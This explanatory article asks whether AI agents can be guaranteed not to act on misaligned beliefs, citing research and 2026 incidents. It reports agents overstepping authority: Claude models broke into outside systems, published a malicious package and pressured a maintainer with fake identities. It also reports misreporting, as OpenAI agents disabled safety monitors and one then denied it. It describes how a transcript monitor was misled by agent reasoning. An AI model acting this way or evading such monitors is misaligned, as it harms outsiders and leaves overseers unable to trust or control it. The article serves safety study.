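# Whether AI agents can be guaranteed not to act on misaligned beliefs

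## What misaligned beliefs are and what a guarantee would promise

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line, a browser or an email account, to take actions that affect things outside it over many steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and maintain computer systems. An agent can do harm simply by being mistaken, for example by deleting live records that it takes for spare copies, or by acting on a permission that nobody gave. A misaligned belief is a false or unwarranted belief about the facts, authorisation or what matters that makes a harmful action look acceptable to the agent. Researchers disagree on whether anyone can guarantee that agents will not act on such beliefs. The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about mathematics, but a good part of it seems to come from people using "guarantee" to mean different promises.

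### Belief, value and action

An agent that manages a company's databases might find a large table that no program seems to use. The table may be a test copy, which engineers make to try out a change and then delete, or production data, the live records the business runs on. The agent can delete the table or ask its owner first. Its choice will depend on how likely it thinks the table is to be a test copy and how much weight it gives to the loss if it is wrong.

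Philosophers can describe this division of labour with a functional account of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that, on this account, a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects, just as a hard drive can be plastic or steel as long as it does a hard drive's job. Perception and inference typically produce beliefs, and beliefs typically produce sincere assertions. Beliefs also produce action, but only in combination with desires. An agent that believes doing A would bring about E, desires E, and has no overriding desire against it will typically form an intention to do A. The database agent reads "test" in the table's name, infers that the table is a copy, and decides to delete it because the agent aims to free storage.

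Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world, so an agent that believes a live database table is a copy is mistaken. A desire for more free storage is not mistaken just because the disks are full. An agent's values, meaning whatever it treats as worth bringing about or avoiding, are like desires in this respect, so checking the table will not correct them.

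Beliefs also come in degrees, usually measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A common way to measure someone's degree of belief is to find the most they would pay for a bet that returns 1 unit if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who would pay up to 0.75 believes it to degree 0.75. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal model from economics in which an agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each multiplied by the probability that the agent's beliefs give to it. This rule can describe what a language model does even if the model never computes that sum.

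### Speaking of belief in AI models

Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. *Are language models rational?* (2024) grants that a model's internal states represent the world but holds that this is not enough for belief, since hopes and suppositions also represent things, and beliefs have their own standards of correctness. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), by contrast, concludes that a wide range of philosophical accounts imply that language agents have beliefs, with the possible exception of psychofunctionalism, which defines belief by the empirical study of human minds.

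An engineer can predict whether an agent will delete a table without settling that argument. She needs a state that she can infer from some of the agent's behaviour and use to predict the rest. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based an account of belief on this idea. In his account, a system believes something if treating it as a rational holder of that belief captures a pattern in its behaviour that other methods of prediction would miss. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the same test for language models but warns that it can be much harder to apply to them than to people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires",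 which leave open whether models really have beliefs and desires.

There is now some evidence that strong models pass the predictive test. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They put the question in each case in 16 ways, some asking for a probability and some for a decision. They then inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When the instructions changed the relative seriousness of the two possible errors, the strongest models also moved their decision threshold roughly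 to the level that maximizes expected utility, but weaker models did this badly.

Smolin and Wilder leave open whether these are "real" beliefs, and their result has limits that matter for agents. They studied single decisions, but an agent makes many in a row. When they let two models reason before answering, about half of the variation in the stated probability for a given case was associated with the particular reasoning the model produced, so two runs of one model can hold different beliefs about the same table. The switching points they tested were between 5% and 33%. When a mistake would do great harm, as with a live database, the switching point is much closer to certainty, and the experiment doesn't show that a model's degrees of belief are orderly there.

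A belief is an internal state that represents something as true and helps to explain what the system does. A professed belief is what the model says it believes, in its answers or its written reasoning, and the two may differ. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first reported that models that had attacked real companies during security tests did so because they believed they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said.

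### Facts, authorisation and what matters

Factual beliefs are about how things are, such as that this table is a copy, this network is a simulation, or this command affects only the test system. An agent can correct most errors in these beliefs if it looks for evidence, but it cannot correct all of them. Suppose the database agent's world model, its representation of how the world works, allows for only two kinds of table, live tables and copies that nothing depends on. If engineers made this table as a copy and a billing program has since begun to read from it, the agent cannot represent the truth. Xu and colleagues define this condition as misspecification. More data will only lead the agent to whichever wrong account fits the data best.

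An agent can have every relevant fact right and still be wrong about what it is authorised to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, open with a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails she might archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived and deleted several emails. The messages were unimportant, but she had not asked the agent to remove them. To measure how common this is, the researchers turned 44 documented cases into 286 tasks in which the agent is technically able to overstep, on the principle that being able to delete a file does not imply permission to delete it. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and setting the models to reason harder made almost no difference.

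Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6%. This is a correlation, and a more careful agent might both ask more and overstep less. The figures also measure only actions, not beliefs. Some of the agents that overstepped may have believed they had permission, while others may never have considered whether they had it, which would be a different fault with the same result.

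Beliefs about what matters are the hardest to separate from values. The database agent might know that the table is live and that its account has permission to delete old tables, but wrongly believe that the owner would hardly miss the records. There is a fact about what this owner cares about, and the agent can be wrong about it, even though philosophers dispute whether there are facts about what matters in itself. *The Shadow Self* (2026) lists errors of this general sort among the causes of harm by agents, which may violate human values because they misinterpret a constraint or form an incorrect belief. But if the agent knows what the records mean to the owner and gives that no weight, the fault is in its values.

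Real cases tend to mix the kinds. In April 2026 an agent was working for PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, in a staging environment, a rehearsal version of the live system. Information Age reported that the agent ran into a problem with a credential and deleted a storage volume that held the production database and its latest backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the agent did not ask anyone first. The hosting company later recovered the data. When the founder demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging and that nobody had asked it to delete anything, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Taken at face value, this means the agent both held a false belief about a fact and disregarded authorisation. But the explanation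 is a professed belief, produced afterwards in reply to an angry question, so it is weak evidence of the state that drove the deletion.

### The same deletion from a bad belief or a bad value

Numbers make the relation between belief and value exact. Let deleting a test copy be worth 1 and let deleting production data cost 1,000. Asking is worth 0.9 in either case, a little less than a correct deletion because somebody has to stop and answer. If *p* is the agent's probability that the table is a copy, the expected value of deleting is

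*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,001*p* − 1,000.

Deleting is better than asking when this exceeds 0.9. That happens when *p* is greater than 1,000.9 / 1,001, or about 0.9999, so an agent with a doubt of one in ten thousand should ask.

| Agent's probability that the table is a copy | Loss the agent counts for live data | Expected value of deleting | Value of asking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
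| 0.98 | 1,000 | −19.02 | 0.9 | asks |
| 0.99999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.9 | deletes |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9 | deletes |

The agent in the top row is well-meaning and fairly sure, and it asks. The agent in the middle row is just as well-meaning. If its evidence supports a probability of 0.99999, it is right to delete. If the evidence supports only 0.98, it is about to take an action with an expected loss of 19, even though it is behaving responsibly given what it believes. The agent in the bottom row has a sensible belief but hardly cares about the records.

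The last two agents issue the same command. In general, an agent that counts the loss as *L* deletes whenever its doubt, 1 − *p*, is smaller than 0.1 / (*L* + 1). Infinitely many combinations of *p* and *L* meet that condition, so an observer cannot tell from one deletion what the agent believed or what it valued. The observer could learn more by varying the evidence and noting when the agent switches from deleting to asking. The agent that counts the loss as 1 deletes until its probability falls to 0.95, while the one that counts it as 1,000 already asks at 0.9999.

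For some purposes, it matters whether an agent causes harm knowingly or by mistake. In one test scenario of *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an agent can use an override code that will stop the rescue of a person in danger. The grading instructions count this as harmful only if the agent understands what the code does. An agent that uses the code believing it will send help passes, because it has made a tragic mistake. This is a reasonable way to grade a model's character but not its safety, since the person dies either way. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) quotes a warning that more capable models can do greater harm when they act on "misaligned internal drives or dangerous misunderstandings of user requests".

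### What "cannot act on it" can mean

A guarantee that the database agent cannot act on a false belief that the table is a copy may mean that the agent never forms that false belief. It reaches 0.9999 confidence only when the evidence warrants it, and asks at any lower confidence. This is the most demanding reading, since it requires the agent to be well calibrated about everything that could make a harmful action look acceptable. It also does not correct bad values, so an agent that counts the loss as 1 will delete the table at 0.98 confidence, however accurate its beliefs are.

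The guarantee may instead promise that the belief will not affect the agent's choice of action. People often set beliefs aside in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's example of someone who believes a ladder is stable but checks it before climbing, because so much depends on it and checking is good policy. A database agent with the same policy would ask before every deletion, even at 0.99999 confidence. The policy is hard to maintain when the agent is sure that this case is an exception, or does not recognise that it is deleting something.

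On the remaining reading, the agent may hold any belief and choose to delete, but the action has no effect. When the agent sends the command, it is refused by a gate, a program that allows or refuses each proposed action before it takes effect. This approach is attractive because it doesn't require finding out why the agent wants to delete. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of such a system for a programming agent, lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the response to each is to block the action. The agent may be overeager, it may make an honest mistake (such as thinking that a resource is only for testing when others share it), it may have been hijacked by hostile text, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own.

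If a gate sends every deletion to a person, the owner loses 0.1 on each table that really was a copy. If it lets the agent delete copies and protects only live tables, it needs a way to distinguish them, and a wrong label in the company's records will cause it to make the same mistake as the agent.

### How strong the assurance is

Under any of these readings, the promise can be stronger or weaker. The weakest kind covers only tested cases, for example that the agent did not delete live data on particular tasks under particular conditions. The result from Zhang and colleagues is of this kind. It covers 286 tasks and four models, so a company with other models and tasks can learn from it that the problem is common, but not how often it occurs in the company's own agents.

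A stronger grade of guarantee gives a probability over a stated distribution of cases. The company might say that, on maintenance requests drawn at random from the kind it received last year, the agent wrongly deletes live data less than once in a hundred thousand requests. The rate would have to be very small because an agent that always deletes without asking gains 0.1 each time it is right and loses about 1,001 each time it is wrong, so it does worse than an agent that always asks if more than about one in ten thousand of its deletions is wrong. The guarantee no longer applies when a new customer, a new tool or an attacker who deliberately chooses the inputs takes the agent outside the stated distribution.

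The strongest grade, a guarantee in the strict sense, covers every case in a stated class. For example, it could promise that no command from the agent's account removes a production table, whatever text the agent reads and whatever it believes. Even this holds only under stated assumptions, such as that the permission system works as designed and that nobody has left a second set of credentials where the agent can find them. Such a guarantee also needs a specification, a precise statement of what must not happen, against which someone can check the system. An example is "No command from this account removes a table on this list." "The agent never acts on an unwarranted belief" is not yet a specification, because nobody has said what would count as warranted in every situation an agent may meet.

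Researchers hold five positions on how much of this is achievable. The first is that no general guarantee is possible, because no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. The second is that developers can limit an agent's actions whatever it believes, by proving that nothing harmful can pass through the interface between the agent and the world. The third relies on a cautious predictor, a separate system that estimates the chance of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Xu and colleagues hold the fourth. They count an agent as safe only if every action that its learnable beliefs could justify is aligned, so they argue that developers must make the beliefs themselves safe. The fifth is that developers can build an agent that defers to people, so that it consults them or lets them stop it even when it is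 certain this is unnecessary.

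## Agents that acted on mistaken beliefs in 2026

In the second half of 2026, two AI developers and a government institute disclosed cases in which agents broke into real systems, tried to deceive real people or weakened safety monitoring. The agents had often written that their actions were harmless or allowed. Anthropic studied its own cases in the most detail, and its findings suggest that even a full record of an agent's reasoning may not show which belief, if any, led to the harm.

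### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered outsiders' computer systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve secret text, the "flag". The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and no prompt listed which systems were in scope. Anthropic ran these tests without the cyberattack filters it uses on its public products.

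Anthropic searched about 141,000 test runs in July and found three of the incidents. The fourth was in one of the runs that search had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed them. It found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. These figures don't measure how often Claude acts on false beliefs, because the scan looked for contact with the internet, and an agent in a properly sealed test can hold the same false belief without reaching anyone outside.

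Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's live database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, and when it found real internet domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it mistook them for scripted actors.

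An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its assigned target when the test environment shut that machine down on schedule. It went looking for the target, reached the internet, and spent about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) trying to work out whether what it had found was real. It ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. It mistook neighbouring systems for other contestants' targets and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

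Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it found a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It wrote that the website and its users were real but attacked anyway, downloading user records and deleting an account. It attacked the same company in four runs. Anthropic took the transcript it had studied most closely and interrupted it at various points to question the model. When questioned, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When asked what the system was, it usually replied that a real company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers.

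The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. The model tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it broke into an outsider's machine that it mistook for part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this case only briefly.

Judging only by what the models said, Mythos 5 and the internal model appear to have been wrong about whether the machines had been built for the exercise, while Opus 4.7 appears to have been right about that but wrong about whether it was authorised to attack them. The Opus 4.6 version seems to have been wrong about both. It usually said that the machines had been built for the exercise, and it always said that it had permission to attack them.

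### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) largely accepted the models' professed beliefs. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). If that were right, the main remedy would be to isolate the test properly and tell the model the truth about it.

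The evidence for this explanation was mostly the models' own written reasoning, which Anthropic had read in a hurry. By September, Anthropic had compared that reasoning with other evidence. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result that the original had received from a computer system, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the original had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real only three times, or about 1% of the time. Some of this gap may be because the copies had to give a verdict and the original did not. But the original left the question unaddressed only 27% of the time, and described the evidence as part of the simulation 72% of the time.

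The gap was smaller for the internal model. Fresh copies of it judged 66% of the evidence from its period of deliberation to be real, compared with 31% in the original reasoning.

Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. That figure had fallen to about 15% by its 250th action and was close to zero when it published the package, some 1,150 actions later, although the evidence that the internet was real had not weakened. The figure also changed abruptly when the software condensed the earlier transcript to save space, falling to almost zero the first time and jumping to about 40% the second. The model's answers seem to have depended more on what was in its context at the time than on what it had learned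 earlier.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% when it was promised that its operators would not see the reply. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

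Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest, although some of its answers contradicted each other and so could not all be honest reports. Anthropic withdrew the July explanation because a stated belief is poor evidence of what caused an attack if it changes with the audience and the length of the transcript.

### Re-running the transcripts with edited evidence

A better way to find out whether a belief caused an action is to change the evidence for the belief and see whether the action changes. Anthropic did this by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a point inside an old transcript. The researchers cut the transcript off near a harmful action and edited what the model would see, for instance by adding details that marked a website as real. They then ran the model from the edited transcript many times, because its response can differ each time. For runs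 of several turns, another Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems so that the model being tested could do no further damage. A grading model counted how often the harmful action recurred, and the researchers compared the result with reruns of the unedited transcript.

If a model attacks because it believes its target is simulated, strong evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often. The table gives the main results, which are comparable only within a model because Anthropic measured "carried on" differently for each one.

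| Model | Edit to the transcript | Re-runs in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | none | about 45% |
| | signs that the system was real | about 45% |
| | a flat statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Opus 4.7 | none | 69% |
| | a record showing a long-established business | 67% |
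| | a notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| | a note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal model, at the point where it had stopped | none | 94.5% |
| | company details changed to look fictitious | 100% |
| | a sentence in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

The results for Opus 4.7 fit a mistaken belief about authorisation fairly well. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, as expected if the model already thought it was, but signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Still, "belief" may be too strong a word. The model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs, and when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Perhaps it had never considered the question,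 which can look the same from outside as holding a mistaken belief. The study by Zhang and colleagues also left this possibility open.

The internal model's conduct depended heavily on whether it thought its target was real. Adding a single sentence to its reasoning saying that the target was real stopped it every time, but it rarely reached that conclusion on its own. When Anthropic re-ran it from the point where it had originally recognised the company and stopped, it stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic had mentioned the original stop as a reason for cautious optimism about newer models, but the re-runs suggest that the stop was partly luck.

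Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. When re-runs included signs that the system was real, the share in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Its written doubts may have had little to do with its choice. Or the doubts may have been genuine, but it gave so little weight to harming strangers that only near-certainty that the target was real could stop it. In that case it resembled the database agent that counts the loss of live records as 1 and deletes them at 98% confidence. The flat statement did stop it from using the original route, so it seems to have given the harm some weight. But if its values were at fault, calling the incident a mistake about the facts leaves out much of what went wrong.

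Corrections also lost their effect quickly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. The internal model and Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and suspects that it also contributed to how the models interpreted new evidence.

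Resampling is limited because every re-run begins with a record of the model already misbehaving, which may make the model more likely to continue, and because invented replies do not perfectly reproduce real systems. Because grading models did most of the counting, Anthropic has more confidence in the differences between conditions than in any single rate.

### Looking inside the models

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One tool, the natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a paragraph describing them. Another, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

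Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description contained a signal that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text suggested it. The template lens detected words of doubt such as "probably" slightly more often where the model was describing a simulation than in comparable passages (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). Both results suggest doubts that the model did not write down.

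These findings are weak evidence. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the template lens yields only single words. The autoencoder described 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless as rationalisations, but a model that is writing an argument for being in a simulation is building a justification. Anthropic treats the findings as inconclusive on their own and gives more weight to the written reasoning and the answers to questions. In the internal model's reasoning, the same tools showed no sign of an unspoken belief that the environment was real, but they did show one point at which the model had established that its internet access was real and went on constructing reasons to continue.

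### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic diagnosed both biased reasoning and recklessness in Mythos 5. It uses "biased reasoning" to mean that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing, and "recklessness" to mean that a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. Biased reasoning is a fault in how the model forms beliefs, but recklessness looks more like a fault in its values, so Mythos 5 is only partly a case of mistaken belief about facts.

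An agent's goals can bias its beliefs, and here the wish to finish the task seems to have helped produce the mistaken belief. That makes the belief harder to correct, because an agent that loses one excuse can look for another. Anthropic saw this happen when it replayed the internal model's deliberation and showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. Every time, the model left the real systems alone but began searching for another target that might be simulated. It helped more to give the model a legitimate way out. When the instructions offered a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model took it in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

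Anthropic looked for a cause in the models' training but found no single one. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4% of training episodes for the recent models it checked, and did not become more common as training went on. Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour in about 0.025% of its training episodes by reasoning, correctly, that the website or application was simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one when they are unsure.

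One of Anthropic's decisions probably made things worse. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and one without those exercises, whose training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, but the company now regards leaving out the exercises as a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of the exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training can evidently reduce biased reasoning, but it did not eliminate it in this experiment.

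### Newer models in a simulated copy of the test

To test newer models, Anthropic simulated a version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model that staged the exercise was trying to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

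In every harmful run, the model said it believed that some part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 usually thought that the whole environment was simulated, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computer systems were real and decided that the people were bots or actors. The newer models did serious harm only after stating that they were in a simulation. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

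However, they were right that the systems in the copy were simulated, so a harmful run there might come from biased reasoning or from a sound inference based on clues in the environment. A model that behaves badly only in simulations is safe only if it can reliably tell when it is in one, and Mythos 5 could not.

The problem also occurs in ordinary programming tasks. When the models could not complete a task without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic also put the newer models into the transcripts of the original incidents, just before a harmful step. They generally avoided that step more often than the models that had caused the incidents, but Opus 5 took it almost every time when put in the internal model's place.

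### When the monitor believes the agent

Anthropic tested its monitors on the three main transcripts. The blocking monitors it had built after the incidents caught the behaviour reliably. The gate used in Claude Code's auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

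Another monitor reads transcripts afterward, including the agent's reasoning, to look for sabotage and unusual recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor is itself a Claude model, and it concluded that the activity was permitted because Mythos 5 repeatedly and mistakenly stated that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

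Hiding an agent's reasoning from monitors is not a general solution. In the internal model's case, the same monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Whether the reasoning helps or misleads a monitor depends on whether the agent has understood its own situation, which the monitor cannot assume.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

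Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published any findings from it by early December 2026. METR published a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but based it solely on an internal Anthropic report from August.

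The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, independently came across similar behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in July, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

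This test had internet access by design, unlike the tests at Anthropic. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes, and that the failure common to those incidents was a lack of monitoring.

AISI wrote in its initial report that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. It did find that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to another false belief, that the task had no solution within its scope. This cannot fully explain the overstepping, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

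AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and that it frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This counts against a mistaken factual belief being the main cause. If the model's answers were sincere, it could have reached the right conclusion and attacked anyway. If they were not, they are no better a guide to what it believed than its written reasoning. The researchers saw similar results in other companies' models, and they recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model has written that it is in a simulation.

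Anthropic published an analysis of the AISI runs on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about why newer models behave better, and the possible reasons are improved training and awareness of being tested. If the newer models behave better because they notice the test, their lower rates of harm are a poor guide to what they would do elsewhere. In its summary of the investigation, AISI (2026) holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

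### OpenAI agents that weakened safety monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during internal programming work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, which had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

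The GPT-6.1 Sol agent may have taken an instruction about chat messages as permission to silence the alerts, which would be a mistaken belief about authorisation. The GPT-6 Astra case is less clear. The agent may not have realised that the code it left out was its monitor, in which case its denial was an honest mistake, or it may have known and lied. Re-running both jobs with an explicit instruction to leave the monitoring alone would help show whether authorisation was the issue.

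## The view that no general guarantee is possible

Agents are computer programs, and mathematicians have known since 1936 that no procedure can answer certain questions correctly about every program. One of those questions is whether a program will ever do something forbidden. People who think no general guarantee is possible usually start with this result, because it holds however skilled the engineers are and however much computing power they have. They often add that nobody can test an agent in every situation it may meet, so good behaviour so far never rules out bad behaviour later. Both arguments are sound within their scope, but people disagree about how much these arguments rule out for a real agent, which has limited memory, time and access to the world.

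### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 finishes, or "halts", while one that keeps adding 1 to a total with no instruction to stop runs forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that determines, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no such procedure exists.

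The usual proof assumes that the procedure exists, calls it H, and then constructs a program, G, that H gets wrong. G takes the code of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input. If H predicts that it would halt, G goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that it would run forever, G halts. When G is given its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about G.

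An observer who runs the program and waits long enough will see it halt if it ever does. But if it never halts, the observer can't learn this by watching, because a program that has run for a year might still stop in the next second.

In 1953, Henry Rice proved a much broader result. If a property concerns what a program does, and some programs have it while others do not, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. One such property is "deletes a live table on some input". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, describe the theorem too broadly, as covering every non-trivial property of a program. It does not cover a program's structure, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and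 Dynamic*. So a developer who cannot predict everything a program will do may still be able to confirm that its code contains no delete command.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody could contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any person. Suppose a function, Harm, could determine whether any given program would harm people. For any program T and input I, someone could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, so that T itself can't harm anyone, and then carries out a harmful routine. The new program reaches that routine only if T halts on I, so Harm would classify it as harmful exactly when T halts. Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

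Agents that act on their conclusions have roughly the form "solve this puzzle, then do the forbidden thing." The database agent reasons about whether a table is a copy and deletes the table if it decides the answer is yes. Predicting whether the agent will ever delete a live table therefore requires predicting whether it will ever conclude that a live table is a copy. If its reasoning can include any computation, with no limit on length, this is as hard as the halting problem. The argument applies even if the agent has no bad intentions.

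The step from this theorem to "superintelligence cannot be contained" is weaker. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A strategy that stopped every harmful program and some harmless ones would keep people safe but would not meet that definition.

Alfonseca and colleagues also have to get from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about one machine, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program on any input. If it has unlimited memory and time, nobody can predict what it will do with every program it might receive, so the conclusion follows even for a single fixed agent. The conclusion does not follow if memory and time are limited.

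Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricting the programs, since engineers already prove that some restricted programs are correct, for instance in train scheduling. But they argue that this cannot help with a superintelligence, which would need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input to work on epidemics, poverty or climate change. This argument seems to conflate how an agent thinks with how it acts. An agent could use any computation to study an epidemic and still have only a few narrow ways to affect anything outside itself.

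### What a gate can confirm about a program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out more exactly what the halting problem rules out. In his setting, an AI assistant writes small programs and a gate decides from the code whether each one may run. The gate is given the rules and has no time limit. It has one rulebook for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and every verdict needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. For example, the certificate that a program breaks a prohibition can be the number of steps after which it does so, which anyone can check by running the program for that many steps.

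Pérez-Acle proves that no pair of rulebooks can be complete for any of the three rules in the table, but the gap is different for a prohibition than for the other two.

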